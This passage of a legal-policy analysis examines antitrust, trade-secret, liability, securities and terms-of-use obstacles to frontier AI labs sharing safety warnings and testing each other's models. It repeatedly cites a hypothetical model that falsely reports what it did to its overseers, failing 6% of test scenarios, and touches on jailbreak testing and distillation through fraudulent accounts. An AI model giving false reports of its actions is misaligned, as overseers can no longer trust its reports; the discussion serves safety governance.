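Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so the pause doesn't violate section 1.

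Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification. The main examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs harms and benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show harm. The companies can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved it in a less restrictive way. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that most American antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason.

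The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. Suppose a jury found that an agreement among AI companies to slow down had made a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers for six months. The loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

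Competitors can break antitrust law by exchanging information even if they don't agree to act on it. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest price they had quoted to a particular customer. They hadn't agreed to charge the same prices, but the Supreme Court found the exchange itself unlawful because it tended to keep prices close together. In 1978 the Court said that such exchanges are not automatically illegal. Their legality depends on what the companies share, how recent and specific it is, and how many competitors the market has.

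Few companies compete in frontier AI. Apart from prices, the most sensitive facts they could share are probably release dates, the abilities of unreleased models and plans for computing power, because a company that knows these things about its rivals can compete less hard. The failure rate of a safety test is much less useful for that purpose.

### Whether safety is a defense

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from discussing fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, bad work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition as the way to get good products, so companies can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition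 itself is harmful.

AI companies that agreed to slow down would make nearly the same argument, since they would say that racing makes AI dangerous. Felstead (2026) concludes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might not accept safety as a justification even under the rule of reason.

The decision still leaves room for other kinds of safety work. The Court said that professional rules may be lawful if they promote competition, so companies can argue that their cooperation makes products better. A warning that helps a rival stop its model from lying to customers fits this argument well, because the customers get a better product and the rival remains free to compete on everything else.

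Private safety standards can also be lawful. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its code. The Court upheld the verdict against them but recognized that safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and the process keeps out members who want to block competitors.

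Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient toward AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. The moral argument is strong, but it may not persuade a court. Courts applying the rule of reason look for benefits to competition, and protecting bystanders is less closely tied to competition than giving customers a more honest model.

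### Five acts, ranked by risk

The ranking below applies these general principles, since courts have had little occasion to apply them to AI safety work.

| Act | Legal risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a rival a bug report | Low | Leave out prices, release plans and any request to delay |
| Sharing test suites | Low | Let each company decide whether to use the tests and what to do about the results |
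| Exchanging unreleased capability results | Moderate | Send them to an outside tester, and keep them from staff who set prices or release dates |
| Agreeing on a release standard | Moderate to high | Use an open process and objective criteria, and keep the standard voluntary |
| Agreeing to delay releases | Very high | Ask for a law that requires the delay |

A bug report is technical and leaves the recipient to decide what to do. The notice in the opening case includes how often the new model gives false reports, but not how good it is at coding or when it will go on sale. It also includes a request for rivals' findings, which is fine as long as they answer only about this flaw. The riskiest addition would be a friendly line such as "we're holding our release until this is fixed, and we hope you will too". The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it.

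An embargo adds some risk because it keeps customers from learning about a defect. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against a group of Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to patients' insurers. The dentists said they were protecting the quality of care, but the Court held that they had withheld information their customers wanted. A 30-day embargo that gives companies time to prepare fixes is much easier to defend than one with no end date.

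Sharing a test suite is a form of joint research. The antitrust risk is higher if the companies also agree not to sell a model that fails the tests, because they have then adopted a release standard.

Sharing unreleased capability results can weaken competition even if the companies agree to nothing else. Suppose OpenAI learns that Google's next model is no better at coding than the one OpenAI already sells. OpenAI can then delay its own next release or keep its prices high, which hurts its customers. Companies sometimes have a good safety reason to share such results, for example if a new model can help make a biological weapon. An outside tester could tell other developers that a model has crossed a danger threshold without giving them its scores. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested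 only each other's released models in 2025.

A release standard directly affects which products reach the market. If the largest developers all agree to sell only models that pass an expensive set of tests, a small competitor may lose its customers because it can't afford the tests. The large developers would also stop competing to be safer than the standard requires. The antitrust risk is far lower if the standard is published, anyone can help write it, and each company decides on its own whether to adopt it.

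An agreement to delay releases limits output, so a court could find it illegal per se. Courts sometimes make an exception when they have little experience with an arrangement, or when a product can't exist without cooperation, as with a sports league. AI companies could argue only the first, because they can build models without cooperating.

Felstead compares four ways to arrange a pause after a model fails a danger test, all taken from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

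- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause, they risk per se treatment.
- If each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails, they have a better argument for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test still takes its rivals' products off the market.
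- If a law requires the pause, complying with it doesn't violate antitrust law.

Felstead points out that the notification duties, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement.

Rivals might all pause after reading the same warning, each for its own reasons. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), similar behavior alone doesn't prove an agreement. But a plaintiff could point to the pauses, the warning and any later calls between executives to suggest that the companies had agreed to pause. Each company should therefore make its decision separately, write down its reasons at the time and not tell its rivals before it tells the public.

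Cooperation that starts as research can also become a way to delay. In 1969 the DOJ accused the major American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to put off installing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies should therefore keep the people who discuss flaws apart from the people who decide on releases.

### Protections that already exist

The closest official guidance on sharing a bug report is a cybersecurity policy statement that the DOJ and FTC issued in April 2014. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The statement doesn't mention AI models. It fits a report about a jailbreak better than one about a model that deceives its overseers, though the agencies' reasoning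 applies equally to both. As guidance, the statement doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection by exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or defenses for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption doesn't cover prices, customer lists or future competitive plans. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers relevant AI research, but recommends that Congress add AI explicitly. Congress let the act lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November and then extended it for short periods. The extension passed in early 2026 ran only to September 30, 2026, so a company should check that the act is in force before relying on it.

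The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is probably the best fit for shared test suites. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the DOJ and FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins can collect only actual losses. In the subscription example, that would reduce the award from $360 million to $120 million. The law covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes an amendment to allow short, reviewable pauses triggered by a specific danger. The law also protects qualifying standards bodies, but that protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part.

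Companies can also describe a plan to the DOJ and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In 2000 the DOJ gave a favorable letter to a research group for electricity companies that wanted to share information about cyber vulnerabilities, and the 2014 statement builds on that letter. Reviews can take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning, but during the pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent health and safety requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. AI companies could ask for the same deadline, or get a standing arrangement approved before they need it. However, a letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

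Competitors have had no general guidance on collaboration since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000, which they considered out of date, without replacing them. The guidelines had described "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to harm competition. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

On February 23, 2026, the FTC and DOJ asked the public what new guidance should cover, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. In their request, the agencies acknowledged that the withdrawal had left industry without guidance in an important area (FTC and DOJ, 2026). The CEI, a free-market advocacy group, asked specifically for guidance on AI safety and security in its reply. Antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in November.

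### European law

European law applies to American AI companies when their agreements affect competition in the EU. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it lists limits on "technical development" as an example. An agreement can still be lawful if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, includes only indispensable restrictions, and leaves real competition in place. This gives companies a clearer way to defend joint safety research than American law does, but they have to prove that they meet all four conditions.

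Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, disclosing sensitive plans at a single meeting can violate antitrust law. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission presumes that a competitor that receives such information and stays in the market will use it, unless the competitor publicly distances itself or reports the disclosure to the authorities. If a rival's notice includes a release date, the recipient's lawyers should therefore object in writing.

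In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks that hold the exhaust-cleaning fluid. AI companies could similarly share a test, but they would be in trouble if they agreed not to do better than the minimum needed to pass it.

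### The request for an exemption

Antitrust became a public dispute in September 2026, when Amodei called for companies to slow down together. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

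Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They rely on public statements and press reports, and treat Amodei's essay as an offer that the other executives accepted.

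The court must decide whether the executives made an agreement or only expressed similar opinions in public. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for an exemption. But they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. A developer that is unsure whether a plan is legal should therefore find out before acting.

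Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But the Buist plaintiffs wrote in September that Congress had enacted no exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption that let such powerful companies collaborate.

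The agencies seem no keener. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" refers to the suspicion that large companies want the exemption to keep smaller ones out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

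In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. According to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance, and several suggested business review letters. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the *Professional Engineers* ruling may bar agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and favored guidance because agencies can easily change it. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" without clear rules.

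The panel is a weak guide to opinion among antitrust lawyers, because the Chamber chose the experts itself and published their answers without names. The Chamber asked them about slowing releases, which is the riskiest form of cooperation. Experts who see no need for an exemption there are unlikely to think one is needed for sharing a bug report.

### A real barrier or an excuse

Companies do have reasons to fear antitrust claims. The Buist case shows how quickly a lawsuit can follow a public discussion, and even a company that wins may spend years in court. Felstead argues that this fear deters useful cooperation whether or not it is legal. The agencies have withdrawn their guidelines, and the 2015 act has repeatedly come close to expiring. A cautious lawyer who sees little commercial benefit in warning a competitor could easily advise against it.

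Six large AI companies already share findings through the Frontier Model Forum under legal advice. This shows that they found the legal risk acceptable despite having a lot to lose, though it doesn't prove that a court would approve. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

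Antitrust law is therefore a good reason not to sign an agreement to pause, but a poor one for withholding a warning. Legal uncertainty about unreleased results and release standards, which fall between these two cases, probably prevents some useful work. Guidance from the agencies would help most there, and would be easier to get than an exemption. Until that guidance arrives, a company that blames antitrust law for its silence should be able to say which part of the warning its lawyers objected to and whether it has asked the DOJ for a review.

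## Protecting secrets and handling liability

A warning that raises no antitrust problem can still reveal trade secrets, and it can become evidence in a lawsuit against the sender or the recipient. The developer in the opening case can keep most of its secrets, because rivals can look for the same deception in their own models without knowing how good its model is. Other safety findings are harder to share without revealing what a model can do.

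### What a finding gives away

The draft notice reveals that the developer has a new model ready for testing and uses a grader that reads the model's reports but not the record of its actions. FMF members don't share unreleased models with each other, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (2026), so rivals may first learn of the model from the notice.

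Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily discover it, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer may share its own secrets, but it loses this protection if it tells a competitor that has no duty to keep them secret. A non-disclosure agreement creates that duty. If the competitor breaks the agreement, the developer can ask a court for an injunction and damages.

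The act allows reverse engineering, and rivals may be able to measure a released model's failure rate themselves, so that rate is a weak secret. Training methods and results from unreleased models are much better protected, which can make recipients wary of seeing them. If Google's engineers read how OpenAI builds a grader and later design a similar one themselves, OpenAI could accuse them of copying. This is another reason to keep the workings of a grader out of a notice.

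Some of the secrets may belong to other people. If the developer found the flaw in a customer's records, its contract with the customer may forbid sharing them, and privacy law may also apply. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, deleting names isn't enough if a reader could still work out who someone is, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The developer can avoid most of these problems by recreating the failure with invented people and files, then checking that the model still fails.

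NDAs also bind employees, but federal law protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a dangerous flaw that breaks no law may not have that protection.

### When the evidence of risk is the secret

The best example of this problem is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August to October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

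Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information. It let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is plausible, because Anthropic couldn't prove that AI was speeding up its research without revealing which tasks its AI now does well and perhaps how others could get the same results. A developer has the same difficulty when it finds that a model can break into software or help design a pathogen.

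The redactions make the conclusion much harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR's main benchmark analysis gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but that other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A year's progress would take about 11 months at 1.1 times the old pace and about four at 2.9 times. METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence that the public can't see, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

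METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic could have published its doubt about the figure without revealing much to rivals.

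Redactions do less harm when the conclusion doesn't depend on the redacted material. In METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato, who answered questions about the evaluation online, said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic refused on December 4 in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), who accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish the material isn't a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. This seems right, since the committee doesn't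 build AI models. If Anthropic is worried about leaks, it could let members read the assessment without keeping a copy.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if outsiders have to rely on judgments they can't inspect. Financial auditors can approve a company's accounts without publishing every record because their profession has agreed on how to check them. Cotra points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator's opinion is therefore a weaker substitute for the evidence than an auditor's.

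### Releasing a model after a warning

Elon Musk has proposed that rivals test each other's models before release. Musk said that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports the remark and argues that such a warning leaves a written record of known risk. A company could avoid that record by staying out of joint testing.

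Receiving a warning doesn't by itself make a company liable. Someone who sues must usually show that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused the harm. American courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

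A warning matters most in deciding whether the company was careless. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a fix costs $10 million and a failure would cause $500 million of harm. If the company reasonably estimates the chance of failure at 1%, the expected harm is $5 million, so it can skip the fix without being negligent. If a credible warning raises that estimate to 10%, the expected harm is $50 million, and skipping the fix is negligent.

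A company that knew of a risk can also have to pay punitive damages. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. A California jury awarded a badly burned passenger about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. The Supreme Court has since said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

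Musk's claim is therefore plausible for a flaw that injures many people after a specific, credible warning. It is less convincing for the opening case, where the typical victim would be a business that lost money by believing a false report. American courts often reject negligence and product-liability claims for purely financial losses and leave businesses with their contracts, which commonly cap what the supplier owes.

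Refusing to read warnings protects a company less than it might hope. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, whatever they actually knew. In Europe, a company can generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but a rival's warning would badly weaken that defense even if the company never opened it. Ignorance still helps against punitive damages, which usually require proof that the company knew of the danger or consciously ignored it. This leaves some incentive to avoid warnings, and Ehsan suggests removing it by making outside testing compulsory for everyone.

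A company that accepts a warning can create a much better legal record by investigating it. If it runs the sender's scenarios, finds no failures and writes down why it released the model, it has evidence of reasonable care. If it finds the flaw and releases the model unchanged, its records will help anyone who sues.

### The sender's exposure

A notice warning rivals about a developer's own flaw adds little to what the developer already knew. But it creates copies at other companies, which a court can order them to hand over even if they signed an NDA. Sending a competitor a lawyer's analysis also usually waives attorney-client privilege, so the developer should keep legal advice out of the notice.

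A sender faces more legal risk if it warns its rivals but not its own customers. In many American states, a manufacturer that learns of a serious danger after selling a product may have to warn the people who use it. A notice to competitors would show that the company knew about the danger and took it seriously. The developer in the opening case faces less risk because its new model isn't on sale and its old one showed no failures in 300 scenarios. A rival that finds the flaw in a model already on sale could have to warn customers immediately, so the embargo should allow any customer warning the law requires.

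A rival could also sue the sender over a false claim about its model that damages the rival's reputation. This is another reason to send each rival the results for its own model privately, since defamation requires telling someone other than the subject.

### Once a developer has public shareholders

A developer that lists its shares on a stock exchange takes on further duties, though it doesn't have to announce every flaw. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that silence alone doesn't violate the main American rule against securities fraud, but a statement can violate it if leaving out a material fact makes the statement misleading. A fact is material if it would be important to a reasonable investor. If an event is uncertain, courts consider both its probability and how large its effect would be. Even a 5% chance of withdrawing the company's main product could be material.

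Not disclosing a flaw can cost a company money, as it did Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2018, Google found a bug in its Google+ social network that had exposed users' private data, and decided not to announce it. Alphabet then told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over those statements, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

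If a listed company published a risk report like Anthropic's in August, shareholders could ask whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading when the company privately thought the claim might be wrong. They would struggle to show that the difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered in itself, but they would have a stronger case if crossing the threshold obliged the company to slow down.

Private warnings can also raise securities-law problems, because recipients may own shares in the developer that sends them. Microsoft, an FMF member, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ehsan. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation FD restricts a listed company from privately giving material news to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, unless they agree to keep it confidential. Anyone who trades on a confidential notice may be committing insider trading. Before sending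 a notice, a listed developer should therefore have its lawyers decide whether the finding is material, and should get recipients to agree to confidentiality.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it hides | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The details the developer removes | The conclusions and the remaining evidence | Readers can't check conclusions that depend on the missing details |
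| Trusted intermediary | The full evidence, from rivals and the public | An outsider's check of that evidence | The intermediary needs the companies' cooperation and may attract hackers |
| Limits on use | Nothing from the recipient | All the technical detail | The sender can't easily detect misuse |
| Legal protection for good-faith sharing | The notice, from people who sue | Frank discussion of mistakes | It could shield a company that shares a flaw but doesn't fix it |
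| Sharing the test instead of the result | The sender's failure rates and most of its methods | Rivals' ability to check their own models | Rivals may see no reason to run the test |

Redaction works better when an outsider can say what is missing. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also read both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but they know which conclusions to treat with caution.

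An intermediary can examine several rivals without showing any of them the others' secrets. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning. It wrote each company a private report, let the companies decide which of their nonpublic information it could publish, and then wrote a public report that they couldn't veto. But until a company had approved information for publication, it could leave without the public finding out. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, partly to protect its working relationships. Customers who want to know which company's model has a flaw would learn little from a public report written this way, though the companies could learn a lot from their private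 reports.

The intermediary also has to protect what it collects. METR has six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its outputs (METR, 2026). It warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to a model, since people could work out the rest by elimination. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but calls the incident a near miss (METR, 2026).

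When engineers can't understand a flaw without technical detail, the developer can share that detail under limits on use, such as the FMF's. It can add some protection by asking each rival to name the safety staff who will read the notice and to keep it from capabilities teams. That won't work perfectly in the opening case, because the people who can fix the deception also run RL training.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals send analyses of their mistakes to specialist organizations. Patients who sue generally can't use those analyses as evidence, but they can still use the original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect the notice a developer sends its rivals, but not its test logs or its decision to release the model. Companies could then discuss flaws more openly while remaining responsible for the harm they cause.

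A developer reveals the least by sharing only the test. It could send its 100 scenarios without its failure rate or any description of its grader, and a rival could still find out whether its own model deceives. The same approach could help with research acceleration, since METR could give every company its method and let each apply it to its own data. But a rival that receives a test with no result has little reason to prioritize it. The developer in the opening case should therefore include its 6% failure rate, which reveals little about the model's abilities and shows why the test is worth running.

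## Getting permission to test a rival's model

The developer in the opening case can buy access to its rivals' released models and run the 100 scenarios attached to its notice, rather than wait for the rivals to run them. But every customer has to accept terms of use, and the large developers wrote theirs partly to stop competitors from using their models to build better ones. Those terms probably allow a test for false reports, but they rule out most tests of safeguards unless the rival agrees.

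### What the standard terms allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service", which includes training a competing model, unless Anthropic approves. They also prohibit reverse engineering and helping anyone else do these things, so a developer can't avoid the terms by hiring a contractor. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires users to get prior authorization to bypass Claude's guardrails, instruct it to produce harmful outputs, or train any AI model on its outputs, even one that doesn't compete with Claude. The policy's current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

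The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement prohibited bypassing safety mitigations and using outputs to develop competing models, except for classifiers that the customer kept in-house. Its definition of reverse engineering included any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of OpenAI's services. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a newer version has been in force since January 1, 2026, so a tester should check whether these clauses have changed.

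In April 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibited developing competing models and trying to extract or replicate Google's models. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* lists the same restrictions in 2026. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* had the broadest wording on competition, prohibiting customers from using the service to "help develop" anything similar to it. Business customers now contract with a company called SpaceX Super Intelligence under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on October 27.

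None of these competition clauses mentions benchmarking or safety tests, so what a tester may do depends on how broadly the rival interprets words like "build" and "develop". The table gives a plausible reading, which no court has ruled on.

| Test | Status under the standard terms |
|---|---|
| Run the false-report scenarios and count failures | Probably allowed |
| Compare scores on public benchmarks | Probably allowed; OpenAI and Anthropic both call this standard practice |
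| Change one condition at a time to find a cause | Unclear, because a rival could call it reverse engineering |
| Ask for harmful content to see whether the model refuses | Risky; Anthropic's policy seems to require authorization |
| Try jailbreaks | Anthropic requires authorization; OpenAI's 2025 agreement prohibited it |
| Train a monitor on the rival's outputs | Anthropic requires authorization; OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed some in-house classifiers |

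The false-report test is fairly safe legally because it gives the model an ordinary task and doesn't try to defeat a safeguard. The legal question gets harder once the developer uses the results. If the developer finds that a rival's model almost never gives false reports and changes its own training to catch up, a strict lawyer could say that it used the rival's service to build a competing product, even though the public would be better off.

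Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken its restrictions. If it suspended a tester after 60 failure-free runs out of a planned 300, the tester could rule out only failure rates above about 5%, instead of the 1% it could reach by completing all 300 without a failure. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also allowed claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, against customers who broke its restrictions.

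The terms do make a developer's private test scenarios less likely to end up in a rival's training data. Anthropic's terms forbid it to train on business customers' inputs, and OpenAI promised in 2025 not to train on them without the customer's consent. The rival's staff may still read the scenarios, since OpenAI's agreement let it use customers' content to enforce its policies.

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, because a developer that runs its own copy doesn't need an account and can read the model's full reasoning. Some licenses set almost no limits on use. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under one of these, the MIT license, and expressly allowed distillation.

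### The August 2025 cutoff

The best-known dispute over these terms began in June 2025, when Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding-tool maker. Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access on July 29. The news came out on August 1, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes Wired's report that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models at coding and creative writing. OpenAI had also checked how Claude responded to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. The results helped OpenAI adjust its models.

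Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that evaluating other companies' systems was "industry standard" (also reported in Crouse's *Claude API Controversy*, 2025). She called Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's access disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

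Both companies could be right, because writing code with Claude and testing Claude are different activities. But Anthropic revoked the API access that OpenAI used for its tests, so a dispute about coding put safety testing at risk too. A developer that wants to keep testing a rival's model should give its safety team a separate account that its product engineers can't use.

Nulty also said Anthropic would "continue to ensure OpenAI has API access" for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The Decoder reported at the time that Anthropic hadn't clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify.

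On August 27, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models. They had run the tests over the summer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). TechCrunch reported that this was before the cutoff, which affected a different team at OpenAI, so the tests don't prove that Anthropic kept its promise. AI News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing* reports that OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini both wanted to extend the testing to future models. That shows goodwill among researchers, but no one has publicly confirmed that OpenAI could use Claude for evaluations after the cutoff, or that Anthropic refused.

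### Why a tester looks like a copier

A company that wants to distill a rival's model sends it many prompts and saves the answers. A safety tester does the same, and Ehsan points out that anyone who can query a model can collect the data needed to distill it. The two differ in what they do with the answers afterward, and the rival can't see that.

The number of requests doesn't reliably distinguish safety testing from copying a model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If each run is an agent task that takes 20 exchanges, testing for one flaw takes 60,000 exchanges. Testing for three flaws would take 180,000, more than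 Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

The content of a safety test can also look like what a copier would collect. In the false-report test, the model works through realistic tasks step by step, and a competitor could use those transcripts to train its own agents. A test with one-word answers would be nearly useless to a copier, but it would reveal little about how an agent behaves. The model's raw reasoning is the most awkward case because it is some of the best material for both testing a model and training a copy.

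The rival could remove the risk of copying by running the scenarios itself and returning only the number of failures. But then it would see the whole test, and the tester would have to trust its count. If the tester runs the scenarios and promises to delete the transcripts, the rival has to trust that promise. An agreement can set penalties for reporting a false count or keeping the transcripts, which the standard terms do only crudely.

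### The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly made

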